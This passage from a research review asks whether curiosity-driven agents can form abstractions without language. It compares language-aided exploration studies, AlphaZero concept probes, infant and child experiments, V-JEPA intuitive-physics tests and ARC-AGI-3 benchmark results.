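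The environments supplied the descriptions. For six tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, a program issued one of 652 possible messages whenever the agent did what that message described. The messages were about going to, opening, picking up and placing coloured objects. The other seven tasks came from MiniHack, which builds on the dungeon game NetHack. They used the game's own messages, many of which were useless, such as "That is a silly thing to zap".

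Across the 13 tasks, language raised the average task reward by 0.27 for AMIGo and 0.35 for NovelD, relative gains of 47% and 85%. The advantage tended to grow with the size of the world. In the smallest of three similar MiniGrid tasks, the agents with and without language ended up performing equally well, but the agents with language did better in the larger ones. Mu and colleagues point out that a bigger map has many more situations but hardly any more messages.

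The study does not fully separate agents with language from agents without it. In MiniHack, even the agents whose exploration reward ignored the game's messages received them as part of their observations. For these tasks, the study therefore measures the effect of adding language to the exploration reward when agents already receive it as input. Every agent also trained on a task reward, and AMIGo's teacher received an extra reward when the student solved the task.

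To find out whether the meaning of the words mattered, Mu and colleagues replaced each message with an arbitrary number, so that "go to the red door" became 1 and "go to the blue door" became 2. The numbers gave the agent no sign that the two messages were related. NovelD did about as well with numbers as with words, but AMIGo's score fell by 0.20, most of the 0.27 that language had added. Mu and colleagues conclude that language helps mainly by grouping situations together, which fits the NovelD result, but the AMIGo result is evidence against it. AMIGo's student has to carry out the goals, so it probably benefits from wording that shows that going to a red door is much like going to a yellow one.

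### Captions as a measure of novelty

Captions can also keep an agent from getting stuck watching the noisy television. Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) note in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* that a person would describe the screen as "a TV with no signal" whatever the pattern of dots. An agent that counts captions instead of images would therefore soon get little reward for watching it.

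Tam and colleagues tested this idea in two simulated 3D worlds. In Playroom, a house full of everyday objects, the agent had to lift an object, put one on a bed or tray, or find a teddy bear or rubber duck. A program with access to the simulator's true state wrote captions of what the agent could see and was doing. The captions affected only the intrinsic reward, and the policy acted on images and the task instruction. The agent learned the lifting task 33% faster when random network distillation used captions instead of images.

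This could be because there are fewer captions than images. The researchers therefore built a control with a different reward. Under this reward, a network learns to caption what the agent sees, and the agent earns more when the correct caption is hard to predict. In the control, a fixed random rule gave the same caption to images with similar low-level features, and each caption came up about as often as before. The resulting groups of images were as coarse as the real ones, but their boundaries no longer followed the meaning of the scene.

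The agent with real captions did better than the one with shuffled captions. Shuffled captions still worked better than novelty in images on the lifting task, so coarseness helps by itself, but they failed on the harder tasks of placing and finding objects. This is the best evidence in these studies that it matters where the boundaries between groups lie.

The researchers then removed the caption program and measured novelty with image encoders trained on captioned photographs. The agent received no captions, yet it learned the lifting and placing tasks 50–70% faster than the baseline, and the finding task 18–38% faster. An encoder trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with one label each, helped with lifting and placing but made finding harder. However, people also chose and named ImageNet's categories, so this control compares full captions with single labels rather than language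 with no language.

One of their experiments came closer to Bengio's conditions because it had no task reward. The agent explored a simulated city of 270 by 270 metres and received a larger reward for views that differed from those it had already seen in the episode. The baseline measured this difference using inverse-dynamics features that the agent had learned itself. Using the encoders trained on captioned photographs instead doubled the area the agent covered, and using the captions themselves increased it up to threefold. This result concerns only the area covered, so it doesn't show whether the agent's policy network also formed better abstractions.

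### Explanations can decide which concept an agent learns

Language changed what the agent explored in those experiments, but it can also affect the agent's representation through the training loss. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gave agents a task reward for picking the odd one out of four objects. One object might be the only green one, while two objects shared each shape, texture and size, so the agent had to compare all four to find it.

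Some agents also had to predict sentences about what they were doing. One kind of sentence named the relevant properties of the object in front of the agent, and another explained why its choice had been right or wrong. The agents did not need the sentences after training. Agents trained with the sentences solved more than 90% of the problems in both a 2D and a 3D world. Agents trained without them learned part of the task in 2D, mostly by relying on position and colour, and did hardly better than chance in 3D.

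A further experiment illustrates why Bengio wanted to leave language out. During training, the odd object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the reward by attending to any of the three. In the test, one object stood out in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only shape chose by shape more than 85% of the time, and the same held for colour and texture. The objects and rewards were identical in all four conditions, so the explanations alone determined which concept the agents used.

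Lampinen and colleagues tested whether other training signals would help as much as explanations. Sentences drawn at random from other situations gave no benefit. Training the agent to reconstruct its input image was not enough either, although an image contains far more information than a sentence. The explanations evidently helped by picking out what was relevant. They add that predictions without words could probably serve the same purpose if they picked out the same features, and that agents could potentially learn most of the tasks without explanations, given enough data.

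They also gave agents a magic wand that could change an object's colour, shape or texture. In each episode, only one of these properties mattered, and the agent had three trials to find out which one before a fourth trial with ten times the reward. Agents with explanations learned to experiment with the wand. Agents without them did not, but they had only the task reward to learn from. Causal Curiosity, whose robots invented their own tests of weight and shape, suggests that a suitable intrinsic reward can also lead to experiments, at least when the agent receives coordinates instead of images. The agents with the wand had no such reward, so the study measures the effect of removing explanations only in task-driven agents.

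### New goals from known words

An agent with language can also recombine words to describe things that have never happened. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built an agent called IMAGINE that invents goals this way. It receives no external reward. It controls a hand in a two-dimensional world with three objects at a time, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cactuses and sofas. It can grasp objects, and it can make animals and plants grow by bringing them what they need.

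After each episode, a program playing the part of a caregiver describes what the agent has achieved. The agent stores these sentences as goals and learns to judge for itself whether it has reached them. It then makes new ones with a simple rule:

1. If two known sentences differ in only one word, treat the two differing words as interchangeable. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" make "grasp" and "grow" interchangeable.
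2. Swap such words in other sentences. "Grasp green tree" then yields "grow green tree".

Some of the imagined goals are impossible, such as growing a lamp, but many are useful. The caregiver never mentioned growing plants. At first, an agent with this goal brought plants food or water equally often, as it would for an animal. Once it began practising imagined goals, it came to prefer water, which is the only one that makes plants grow.

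Agents that imagined goals succeeded 76% of the time on goals that the caregiver had never described, compared with 51% for agents that didn't. Imagining goals made of random words did not significantly improve success, so the benefit came from sensible combinations of words. The benefit also depended on a network that processed each object separately. Agents whose network processed the whole scene at once succeeded only about 15% of the time, whether or not they imagined goals.

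IMAGINE uses no task reward, but its designers gave the agent a lot of other help. The agent received each object's type, colour, size and position as numbers, and the caregiver chose what to describe and put the objects needed for each goal into the scene. Both groups of agents used language, so the gap between 76% and 51% measures the benefit of recombining sentences rather than the benefit of having language.

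### Missing abstractions or a designer's list?

These results can be read in two ways. Curiosity about raw observations may miss the abstractions that matter, in which case language makes up for a real weakness in the objective. Alternatively, the descriptions may already contain what the agent's designer thinks matters, in which case only one of the agents being compared was given the answers.

The controls help to separate the readings because each removes a different part of what language provides.

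| Control | What it kept | What it removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers for messages (Mu and colleagues) | The grouping of situations | The meaning of the words | Little change for NovelD; AMIGo lost most of its gain |
| A fixed reward for every message (Mu and colleagues) | The list of messages | Any preference for new or difficult ones | The agent failed to learn |
| Shuffled captions (Tam and colleagues) | The coarseness of the groups | Boundaries that follow meaning | Worse than real captions; failed on harder tasks |
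| Unrelated explanations (Lampinen and colleagues) | Sentences to predict | Their connection with the situation | No benefit |
| Reconstructing the image (Lampinen and colleagues) | Plenty of information | The selection of what is relevant | Not enough to learn the tasks |

The failure of the fixed reward counts against a crude version of the second reading, since a list of messages did not help without a measure of novelty or difficulty. The messages also did not give away the solutions, since an agent in MiniGrid needed only 6 to 12 of the 652 to complete a task. But all 652 concern the kinds of objects and actions that make up the tasks. None concerns details such as the third tile from the left or the shade of the floor, which a raw novelty reward encourages an agent to explore just as much.

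The numbered messages are the most revealing control. An agent that receives "1" whenever it reaches a red door has no language in any ordinary sense, but it still benefits from a person's decision to treat every way of standing at a red door as the same event. Experimenters must therefore remove not only words but any signal that sorts situations into human categories.

The controls are good evidence that grouping by meaning improves exploration, and that the baseline rewards do not produce such groups on their own. They leave open whether another intrinsic reward could. The city baseline comes closest to testing this, because the agent learned its own inverse-dynamics features, and these performed clearly worse than features from captioned photographs. But inverse dynamics is only one way to learn features, and it keeps mostly information about the agent's own actions. METRA, which measures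 how many steps apart two situations are, would group them differently.

A direct test would use the same reward formula throughout, with no task reward, and compute novelty over four inputs: images, groups the agent learned by itself, the designer's groups labeled with numbers, and shuffled groups. If the agent's own groups worked as well as the designer's, curiosity would not need the designer's groups. Probing the policy network afterwards would show whether better exploration had also led to better abstractions.

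### Chess concepts without language

AlphaZero is the best example of an agent acquiring human-like concepts without words. DeepMind's program started from random weights, learned chess by playing against itself without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined its network for concepts that chess players use.

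"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" takes most of its main concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose hand-written formula for judging positions has separate terms for king safety, mobility, threats and so on. It adds 116 narrower concepts, such as forks and pins. For each concept, it fits a linear probe to every layer of AlphaZero's network at many points in training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. The probes could use only a small part of each layer's 16,384 values, which made it harder for them to compute a concept rather than read it from the network.

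Many concepts became much easier to decode from AlphaZero's network during training, often from around step 32,000 of a million. From step 64,000 onwards, a probe applied after ten of the network's 20 blocks explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. A probe could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and its accuracy increased in deeper layers. The network therefore seems to compute some of the opponent's possible moves without the separate search that AlphaZero uses when it plays.

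The study has several of the controls that Bengio's test would need. McGrath and colleagues fitted the same probes to the raw board, to see what the network had added, and to random targets, to check that the probes couldn't fit arbitrary data. They also tracked the network from its random starting weights, which showed what training had contributed. A second training run developed similarly.

A probe may pick up something that merely correlates with a concept, and even perfect accuracy doesn't prove that the network uses the concept to choose moves. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to detect with probes. A probe's errors can still be informative. Among the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off, 12 had predictions that were too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The network had apparently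 registered the capture, which Stockfish's score leaves out because Stockfish handles it through search.

A probe for a known concept also can't find one that people lack. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a later study of AlphaZero, looked for such concepts, which can't have come from human language because no human player had them. It reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games, and describes a method for extracting new concepts from the network without naming them first. Four leading grandmasters then studied example positions to test whether people could understand and apply the concepts.

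AlphaZero shows that an agent can form rich abstractions without language. It doesn't show that an agent can form them without a task, because the network learned to predict who would win and to choose moves that led to winning. A threat of checkmate matters to the agent because checkmate ends the game and determines the reward. The designers also gave AlphaZero the rules to use in its search and a board representation that already separated the types of piece.

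Researchers could run the same probes on a network trained to play chess with only a curiosity reward and no information about who won. If the network represented mobility and forks but not king safety, that would suggest that the first two concepts come from how the pieces move and the third from the aim of the game. The researchers would also have to hide the end of each game from the network, as Burda and colleagues did with Atari, because stopping at checkmate would reveal that checkmate is special.

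### Language models as judges of what is interesting

Some researchers instead let a language model decide what a curious agent should find interesting. Several systems did this in 2023, but they relied on environments that describe events in words, on large existing datasets or on ready-made high-level actions. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) avoids these requirements by having the model judge images. It is motivated by the problem that an agent can't know something is interesting before trying it and seeing the consequences. A robot at a desk might explore by hitting the surface at different speeds and never open the drawer. Sancaktar had earlier tried to improve free play by rewarding order, whereas *SENSEI* draws on human judgement.

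1. An agent explores with Plan2Explore, which rewards disagreement between predictors, and records images.
2. GPT-4 receives a short description of the environment and pairs of these images, and picks the more interesting one of each pair.
3. A network learns from these choices to give any image a score for interestingness.
4. A new agent explores with a reward that combines this score with disagreement. Disagreement counts for more once the agent has reached an interesting situation, so that it goes there first and then tries something new.

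The score peaked when a simulated robot opened a drawer or a MiniHack character picked up a key. The agents interacted with objects more than agents using Plan2Explore alone did, and their world models helped them learn later tasks quickly.

The agent in step 4 nominally meets two of Bengio's conditions, because it never reads a word and has no task reward. But GPT-4 learned from human writing, and its preferences reach the agent as a single number per step. These preferences affect the world model's representation as well as the agent's exploration. Sancaktar and colleagues train the world model to predict the interestingness score along with the next image, so its representation has to contain whatever the score depends on. If a probe found "drawer open" in this world model, the concept might have come from GPT-4.

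*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for the world model itself. One model predicts what will happen next in a text-only game about growing plants and animals. Another writes hypotheses about the rules, which go into the first model's prompt. A small separate network explores without a task reward and gets a higher reward for events that the first model predicts badly under the current hypotheses.

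The table shows how often the right outcome was among the model's three most likely predictions, for each way the explorer gathered evidence.

| Evidence for the hypotheses | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a big herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no hypotheses) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random actions | 18% | 0% | 4% |
| Reward for surprisal | 74% | 2% | 29% |
| Reward for learning progress | 3% | 0% | 0% |
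| Ideal mix of events, chosen by the designers | 94% | 25% | 46% |

Rewarding surprisal produced much better evidence about plants than random actions did. Rewarding learning progress did worse than random actions, because the explorer mostly gathered examples of simple movement. Surprisal worked partly because the game's sentences about complicated events were harder for the language model to predict, which led the explorer to exactly the events the designers cared about. Levy and colleagues don't expect this pattern to hold in more complex worlds.

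In another test, the game's observations were reworded but its rules stayed the same. Accuracy on all three kinds of growth fell to zero with every source of evidence. Many hypotheses were just quoted examples of events in the old wording. An abstraction such as "plants need water" should still have worked after the change, so the agent had mostly learned something narrower, even though a language model wrote its theories.

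### Agents with no assigned goal

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) removed the reward. They connected a coding assistant based on Claude Opus 4.7 to a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. A program prompted it to begin, and to continue whenever it stopped. Thirteen copies ran for 30 hours each. Every hour, the island reset and the assistant lost its context, but it kept the notes it had written to files.

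The agents climbed hills, built towers, laid out star constellations in cubes and went bowling with the rock. Some of what they did looked like research. Six found that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it mid-jump, which the designers hadn't known their simulator allowed. One agent reasoned that a throw while falling should then go less far, tried it, and was right.

Cloos and colleagues compared these agents with copies that had never been on the island. Each had an hour to put as many objects as possible on the highest point. The experienced agents placed 10.3 on average and the newcomers 3.5. Both groups used the same model weights, so the difference had to come from the notes. The researchers confirmed this by deleting particular entries. On this island, a rock that lands hard enough creates new cubes. When they erased every mention of that from one agent's files, it went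 from building an average of six five-block towers in an hour to two, while its results on three other tasks did not change.

These experiments show more precisely than most work on curious agents which piece of knowledge supports which ability. But they can't show whether an objective produces abstractions by itself, because the agents had no intrinsic reward and their networks did not change. Most of the agents also had an instruction file that described them as curious and easily bored, although five additional agents ran without it. The agents' observations were text that listed every object by name, shape and position.

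Most importantly, the language model was trained on text about towers, bowling and velocity before it was used on the island. The usual control, a copy of the network with random weights, doesn't help here because it couldn't produce a sensible command or a hypothesis. One agent noted that the ring flew farther than other objects and mistakenly attributed this to aerodynamics. The simulated island has no air resistance, so the agent couldn't have learned the idea there, and it must have come from the model's training text.

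The rule about the rock is different, since real rocks don't produce cubes and the agents could only have learned it by trying. They discovered a new fact, but they already had the concepts of a rock, a cube and an impact. An agent without language would have had to form those concepts before it could discover the rule.

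## Comparisons with infants, children and adult players

Babies know some things about objects before they can talk, and Bengio cites this as evidence that a learner can acquire abstractions without words. How well this supports the proposal depends on how much of that knowledge comes from a baby's own experience rather than from evolution or other people.

### What infants expect of objects

Infants can't describe what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. An experimenter shows a baby two nearly identical scenes, one of which is impossible, such as a scene in which a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If the baby looks longer at the impossible scene, the experimenter infers that the baby expected something else. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) lists experiments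 of this kind on object permanence (things still exist when they are out of sight), solidity, gravity and support, which is the concept behind Bengio's pile of blocks.

Another possible explanation for looking times is that an impossible scene has to look different from a possible one. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* reports that developmental psychologists still disagree about whether that visual difference alone could hold an infant's gaze.

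Infants' behavior with objects is better evidence. *Exploring Exploration* (Kosoy, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2015 study by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson in which 11-month-olds saw an object seem to violate solidity or support. The infants then chose to explore that object instead of a new one. Infants also learn more about such objects, and may bang a ball that seemed to roll through a wall, as though trying to explain what happened.

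With a simple novelty reward, these infants would have chosen the new object, so they behaved more like agents rewarded for prediction error. But infants can't be seeking surprise alone. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* points out that a child who did could get stuck watching the random pattern of raindrops, a natural version of the noisy television. Infants also prefer things that are neither too simple nor too complex, as expected if they seek learning progress.

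### What evolution and other people contribute

Elizabeth Spelke and other psychologists think evolution supplied part of what infants know. Under their core-knowledge hypothesis, humans have innate or early-developing systems for reasoning about objects, space, number and other agents. Garrido and colleagues note that primates, marine mammals, birds of the crow family and chicks also have some grasp of how objects behave, so this grasp doesn't require language. But a newly hatched chick has had very little time to learn, so it probably inherited some of this ability. Evolution resembles training on a task, because it favoured animals whose expectations helped them survive.

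An agent with random starting weights lacks this inheritance. If it fails Bengio's test, the same objective might still work for a learner that already divides the world into objects. In Sancaktar and colleagues' free-play experiments, for example, agents with an ordinary network took much longer to benefit from the same kind of reward than agents with a built-in list of objects. An experimenter who had tried only the ordinary network and stopped early would have thought the reward nearly useless. Experimenters should therefore test an objective with and without built-in structure, and count that structure as something they supplied.

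Infants also learn from the people around them. Wu, Merrick and Gweon (2024), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, tested 156 infants aged 12 to 18 months. An experimenter drew a ball from a box of red and white balls and looked at it with either a surprised or an unsurprised expression before showing it to the infant. After an unsurprised expression, infants looked longer at a ball of the rarer colour. After a surprised expression, this difference disappeared or reversed. The infants evidently used the adult's expression to revise what they expected, so other people can teach infants about the world without language.

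Words may help infants sort objects into kinds. In 2002, the psychologist Fei Xu reported experiments in which nine-month-olds had to work out whether one or two objects were behind a screen. They did better if they heard a different name for each object. One name for both did not help, nor did two different tones, sounds or emotional expressions. Infants are therefore weaker evidence that a learner can form categories such as "duck" and "ball" without words than that it can come to expect, without words, that objects are solid and fall without support.

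### Intuitive physics from video alone

V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, starts with random weights and so inherits nothing. It learns from video frames, without words, actions or rewards:

1. An encoder turns a video with some parts hidden into a representation.
2. A predictor guesses the representation of the hidden parts.
3. Training reduces the gap between this guess and the representation that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the uncovered video.

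Garrido and colleagues tested neural networks much as psychologists test infants. Each network saw the beginning of a video and predicted the representation of what came next, and its prediction error served as a measure of surprise. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and counted a pair as correct if the impossible video produced more surprise. Guessing would give 50%. The largest network scored 98% on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel.

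They then trained a smaller version five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks.

| Property | Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

The untrained networks are the control required for Bengio's test, and their 58.4% for support shows that simple visual features are enough to predict the answer in some videos. The figures are best cases, because for each property the researchers used the amount of each video that gave the highest score.

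V-JEPA learned a good deal about support and object permanence from a training loss, without any reward. The choice of loss seems to matter, since a network that predicted pixels did little better than untrained ones, though it had trained on different videos from V-JEPA. Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge doesn't have to be innate, at least for a deep network, but their result doesn't show that human infants learn this way.

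The network also had help that a curious agent would lack, because people had decided what to film. Its training data included tutorials on subjects such as cooking. When the researchers trained it only on short clips of simple movements, such as throwing something, it scored close to chance. With just 128 hours of tutorials, it still scored above 70% on every property they considered, although they repeated the videos until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years of footage. In Bengio's experiment, the intrinsic reward would have to lead the agent to data as useful as these tutorials.

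Acting might help most with solidity and collisions, where V-JEPA did not clearly beat untrained networks. Both involve contact between objects. Garrido and colleagues suggest that contact may be rare in the videos, that the clips of three to four seconds may be too short, or that a learner may have to handle objects itself. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) also suggests that watching may not be enough. A curious agent could produce collisions as often as needed, so it would be worth training the same kind of network on recordings of its play.

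The surprise scores also leave open whether V-JEPA has an internal variable for "unsupported" that a simple probe could read.

### Children in mazes

Other studies have put people in environments used for agents. Kosoy and colleagues gave children a controller for DeepMind Lab, a 3D simulator, with the same four movements an agent would have. The children first explored a maze freely, then looked for a "gummy" in a maze with the same layout. Those who had explored about 22% of the first maze needed 95 steps on average to find it. Those who had explored about 44% needed 89, and the most thorough explorers, who had covered up to 71%, needed 66. The knowledge the children gathered while exploring without a goal seems to have helped them find the gummy later.

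The researchers also compared the children with depth-first search, a procedure that follows each path to a dead end and then returns to the most recent untried turning. The children's choices matched it 90% of the time when they explored freely and 96% when they were looking for the gummy.

In a second experiment, with children aged four to six, the experimenters placed small rewards along the route to the goal. Early data suggested that children explored less of the maze when these rewards were present. This fits Bengio's reason for removing task rewards, although the children did no worse when the experimenters later blocked the route.

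Kosoy and colleagues expect most RL agents to explore less systematically, because the agents have to stumble on something interesting before they earn a reward for it. They did not run any RL agents to test this. Their reasoning applies less to Plan2Explore, which uses its world model to look for promising places before visiting them.

### People and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* directly compares children, adults and agents in Crafter, the Minecraft-like game in which curious agents had barely beaten random play. The analysis covers 26 children aged eight or older (average 9.4) and 24 adults. They watched a short video about the controls and played for up to 20 minutes, without a score or a stated goal. The agents trained for a million steps, with 13 runs for each type of reward.

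Adults explored better than the agents with intrinsic rewards on all five measures, which included the share of achievements unlocked and the share of the map visited. Agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance. However, 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had already played Minecraft, which gave them an advantage. The agents received labels such as "tree" for each cell, so they did not have to learn to recognize objects visually, but they were not told that wood is useful for making tools.

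The researchers then calculated three quantities from each person's recorded play:

- **Entropy:** how evenly the player spread their time over different situations.
- **Empowerment:** how much the player's actions determined what followed, added up over all situations.
- **Information gain:** how new each combination of situation and action was, on average.

People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked significantly more achievements, but information gain showed no such relationship. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so the researchers suggest that agents might seek variety first and control later.

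These correlations don't show what motivated the players. The researchers defined a situation partly by the player's inventory, so making a pickaxe, which unlocks an achievement, also puts the player in a new situation and tends to raise entropy. The pickaxe also gives the player new ways to affect the world, which tends to raise empowerment. Some of the correlation therefore likely comes from how the measures were defined.

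The result for information gain is also weaker than it looks, because the study measured it with the logarithm of a count. Trying ten different actions once each scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per action, even if none of them does anything, while repeating one action ten times scores ln(11)/10 ≈ 0.24 per action. This measure rewards novelty, not what a player learned about the rules. People could still have been seeking information about the rules.

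The study also recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often also unlocked more achievements per game (ρ = 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match in rank). Adults showed no such pattern. Ten children are too few to establish that talking helped, but even free play by an eight-year-old involves language.

### Questions after free exploration

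The Crafter study measured what players did but not what they had learned. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol called WorldTest that separates the two. A person or agent first explores a world without reward, with the option to reset it at any time, and then faces a task in a modified version of that world.

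AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, with three tasks for each:

- fill in the hidden part of the last frame of a recording, by choosing from six options;
- notice when one of the rules changes;
- reach a specified arrangement of the grid.

The tasks test whether knowledge carries over to new conditions, which the Unsupervised RL Benchmark did not do. WorldTest measures only behaviour, so it can compare people with any kind of agent, but it can't show what an agent represents. Exploration also isn't quite task-free, because participants know beforehand which of the three types of question they will face. Someone who expects to be asked about rule changes may explore differently from someone who is just curious.

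Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better on every type of task. But the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts, while each model had one attempt. On a pass-or-fail problem, the human score was therefore full marks even if only five of the 20 people solved it.

The differences in how people and models explored are more interesting than their scores. Resets and waiting each made up about an eighth of the distinct actions that people tried, but together they made up less than 7% for every model. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had done before it, as an experimenter would to check a result or change one detail. The models tended to keep using the rules they first inferred, even when they recognised that the test contradicted those rules.

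### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players have to explore to work out both the rules and the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Their designers tried to rely only on core knowledge, namely objects, basic geometry, simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. People may be born with some of this knowledge, but a network has to learn it or get it from its designers.

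The score for each level compares the number of actions an AI system needs, a, with the number a typical successful person needed, h:

level score = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

If a person completes a level in 10 actions and a system takes 100, the system scores (10/100)² = 1% on that level. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

The foundation calls the games 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people completed each one. Many people did not finish, however. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games reached the end. Since h comes only from people who completed the level, it represents a fairly good player.

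In March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. By November, several had matched these players, according to the leaderboard of ARC Prize.

| System | Month in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 2.82% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | 10.05% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% |

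How a system keeps track of its earlier reasoning greatly affects its performance. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and up to 99.9% when it could also carry forward its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. With its hidden reasoning available, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

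GPT-6 Astra recorded objects, controls and rules in a compact shorthand it made up as it played. Its notes resemble the statements about a few variables that the consciousness prior describes. But all the systems in the table are language models, and they receive the games as text, as OpenAI explains in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. They had learned from human descriptions of objects, games and rules before they saw the first frame. Their scores show that AI systems can now explore and understand unfamiliar worlds very efficiently, but not whether an objective would produce the necessary concepts without language.

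Adult players evidently bring similar knowledge even to games without words or symbols. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked 64 people to think aloud while playing the public games, and analysed 144 successful attempts. In about a quarter of these, the player compared something in the game to something familiar. One player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, tried it and found that it wasn't. Language models made such comparisons about as often.

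People and models differed more in how they described the rules. Half of the human records contained a rough description that left out details, compared with 14% of the records from successful language models. One player said an enemy followed their path, and the player planned to lead it on a detour without working out how far behind it would be. A model playing the same game listed the five rows that an enemy patrolled and the length of its round trip. The player's description is closer to Bengio's idea of an abstraction because it kept only what mattered for the plan. However, people may know more than they say aloud, and a model may write down details because it will need them later.

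### Learning the rules of a game without language

Systems without language have also played early versions of these games, in a contest described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). The winner, StochasticGoose, was an image network that learned which actions would change the picture and preferred those, a crude way of seeking control. It scored 12.58%, against 8.04% for the best entry with a language model. But it used about 256,000 actions, more than 20 times as many as the language-model entry, and ARC Prize acknowledged that random search worked too well in some of the early games.

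*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly whether such a network learns rules. The researchers identified 69 recurring rules in 20 public games, such as "this tile rotates whatever is on it". Each time a rule takes effect counts as one exposure. They score a world model only on the cells that the rule changes, because copying the previous frame would get 98.8% of all cells right.

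Their own world model, WARC, is a small network that first trains on recordings of people playing other games from the benchmark. In a new game, it predicts each frame and updates its weights after seeing the result. It reached an average accuracy of 70% on half the rules within 36 exposures, and on 62% of them within 100. That was more than twice the share for any other system they tested, including a language model that read the frames as text. A copy of WARC that could not update its weights learned few of the rules.

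After training on one person's recording of a level, the network also got better at predicting moves and clicks that occurred only in other people's recordings, so it had not just memorised its training data. On the next level, which has the same rules but a new layout, its accuracy was slightly lower for key presses and much lower for clicks. Some of the rules it learned therefore carried over, but less reliably when the player could click on many different objects.

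WARC learned to predict these rules without sentences or rewards, so the study is one of the closest recent ones to Bengio's proposal. However, WARC was not built with a small attended state, and it learned from recordings in which people chose every action. Those people were trying to win, so the recordings are full of the events that matter in each game. Onoda and colleagues also connected WARC to a program that explores by itself, which tripled the program's efficiency score. But that program follows a fixed search method and does not learn to explore from an intrinsic reward. Comparing versions of WARC trained on recordings of a curious agent, human play and random play would show how much its success depends on the people who played.
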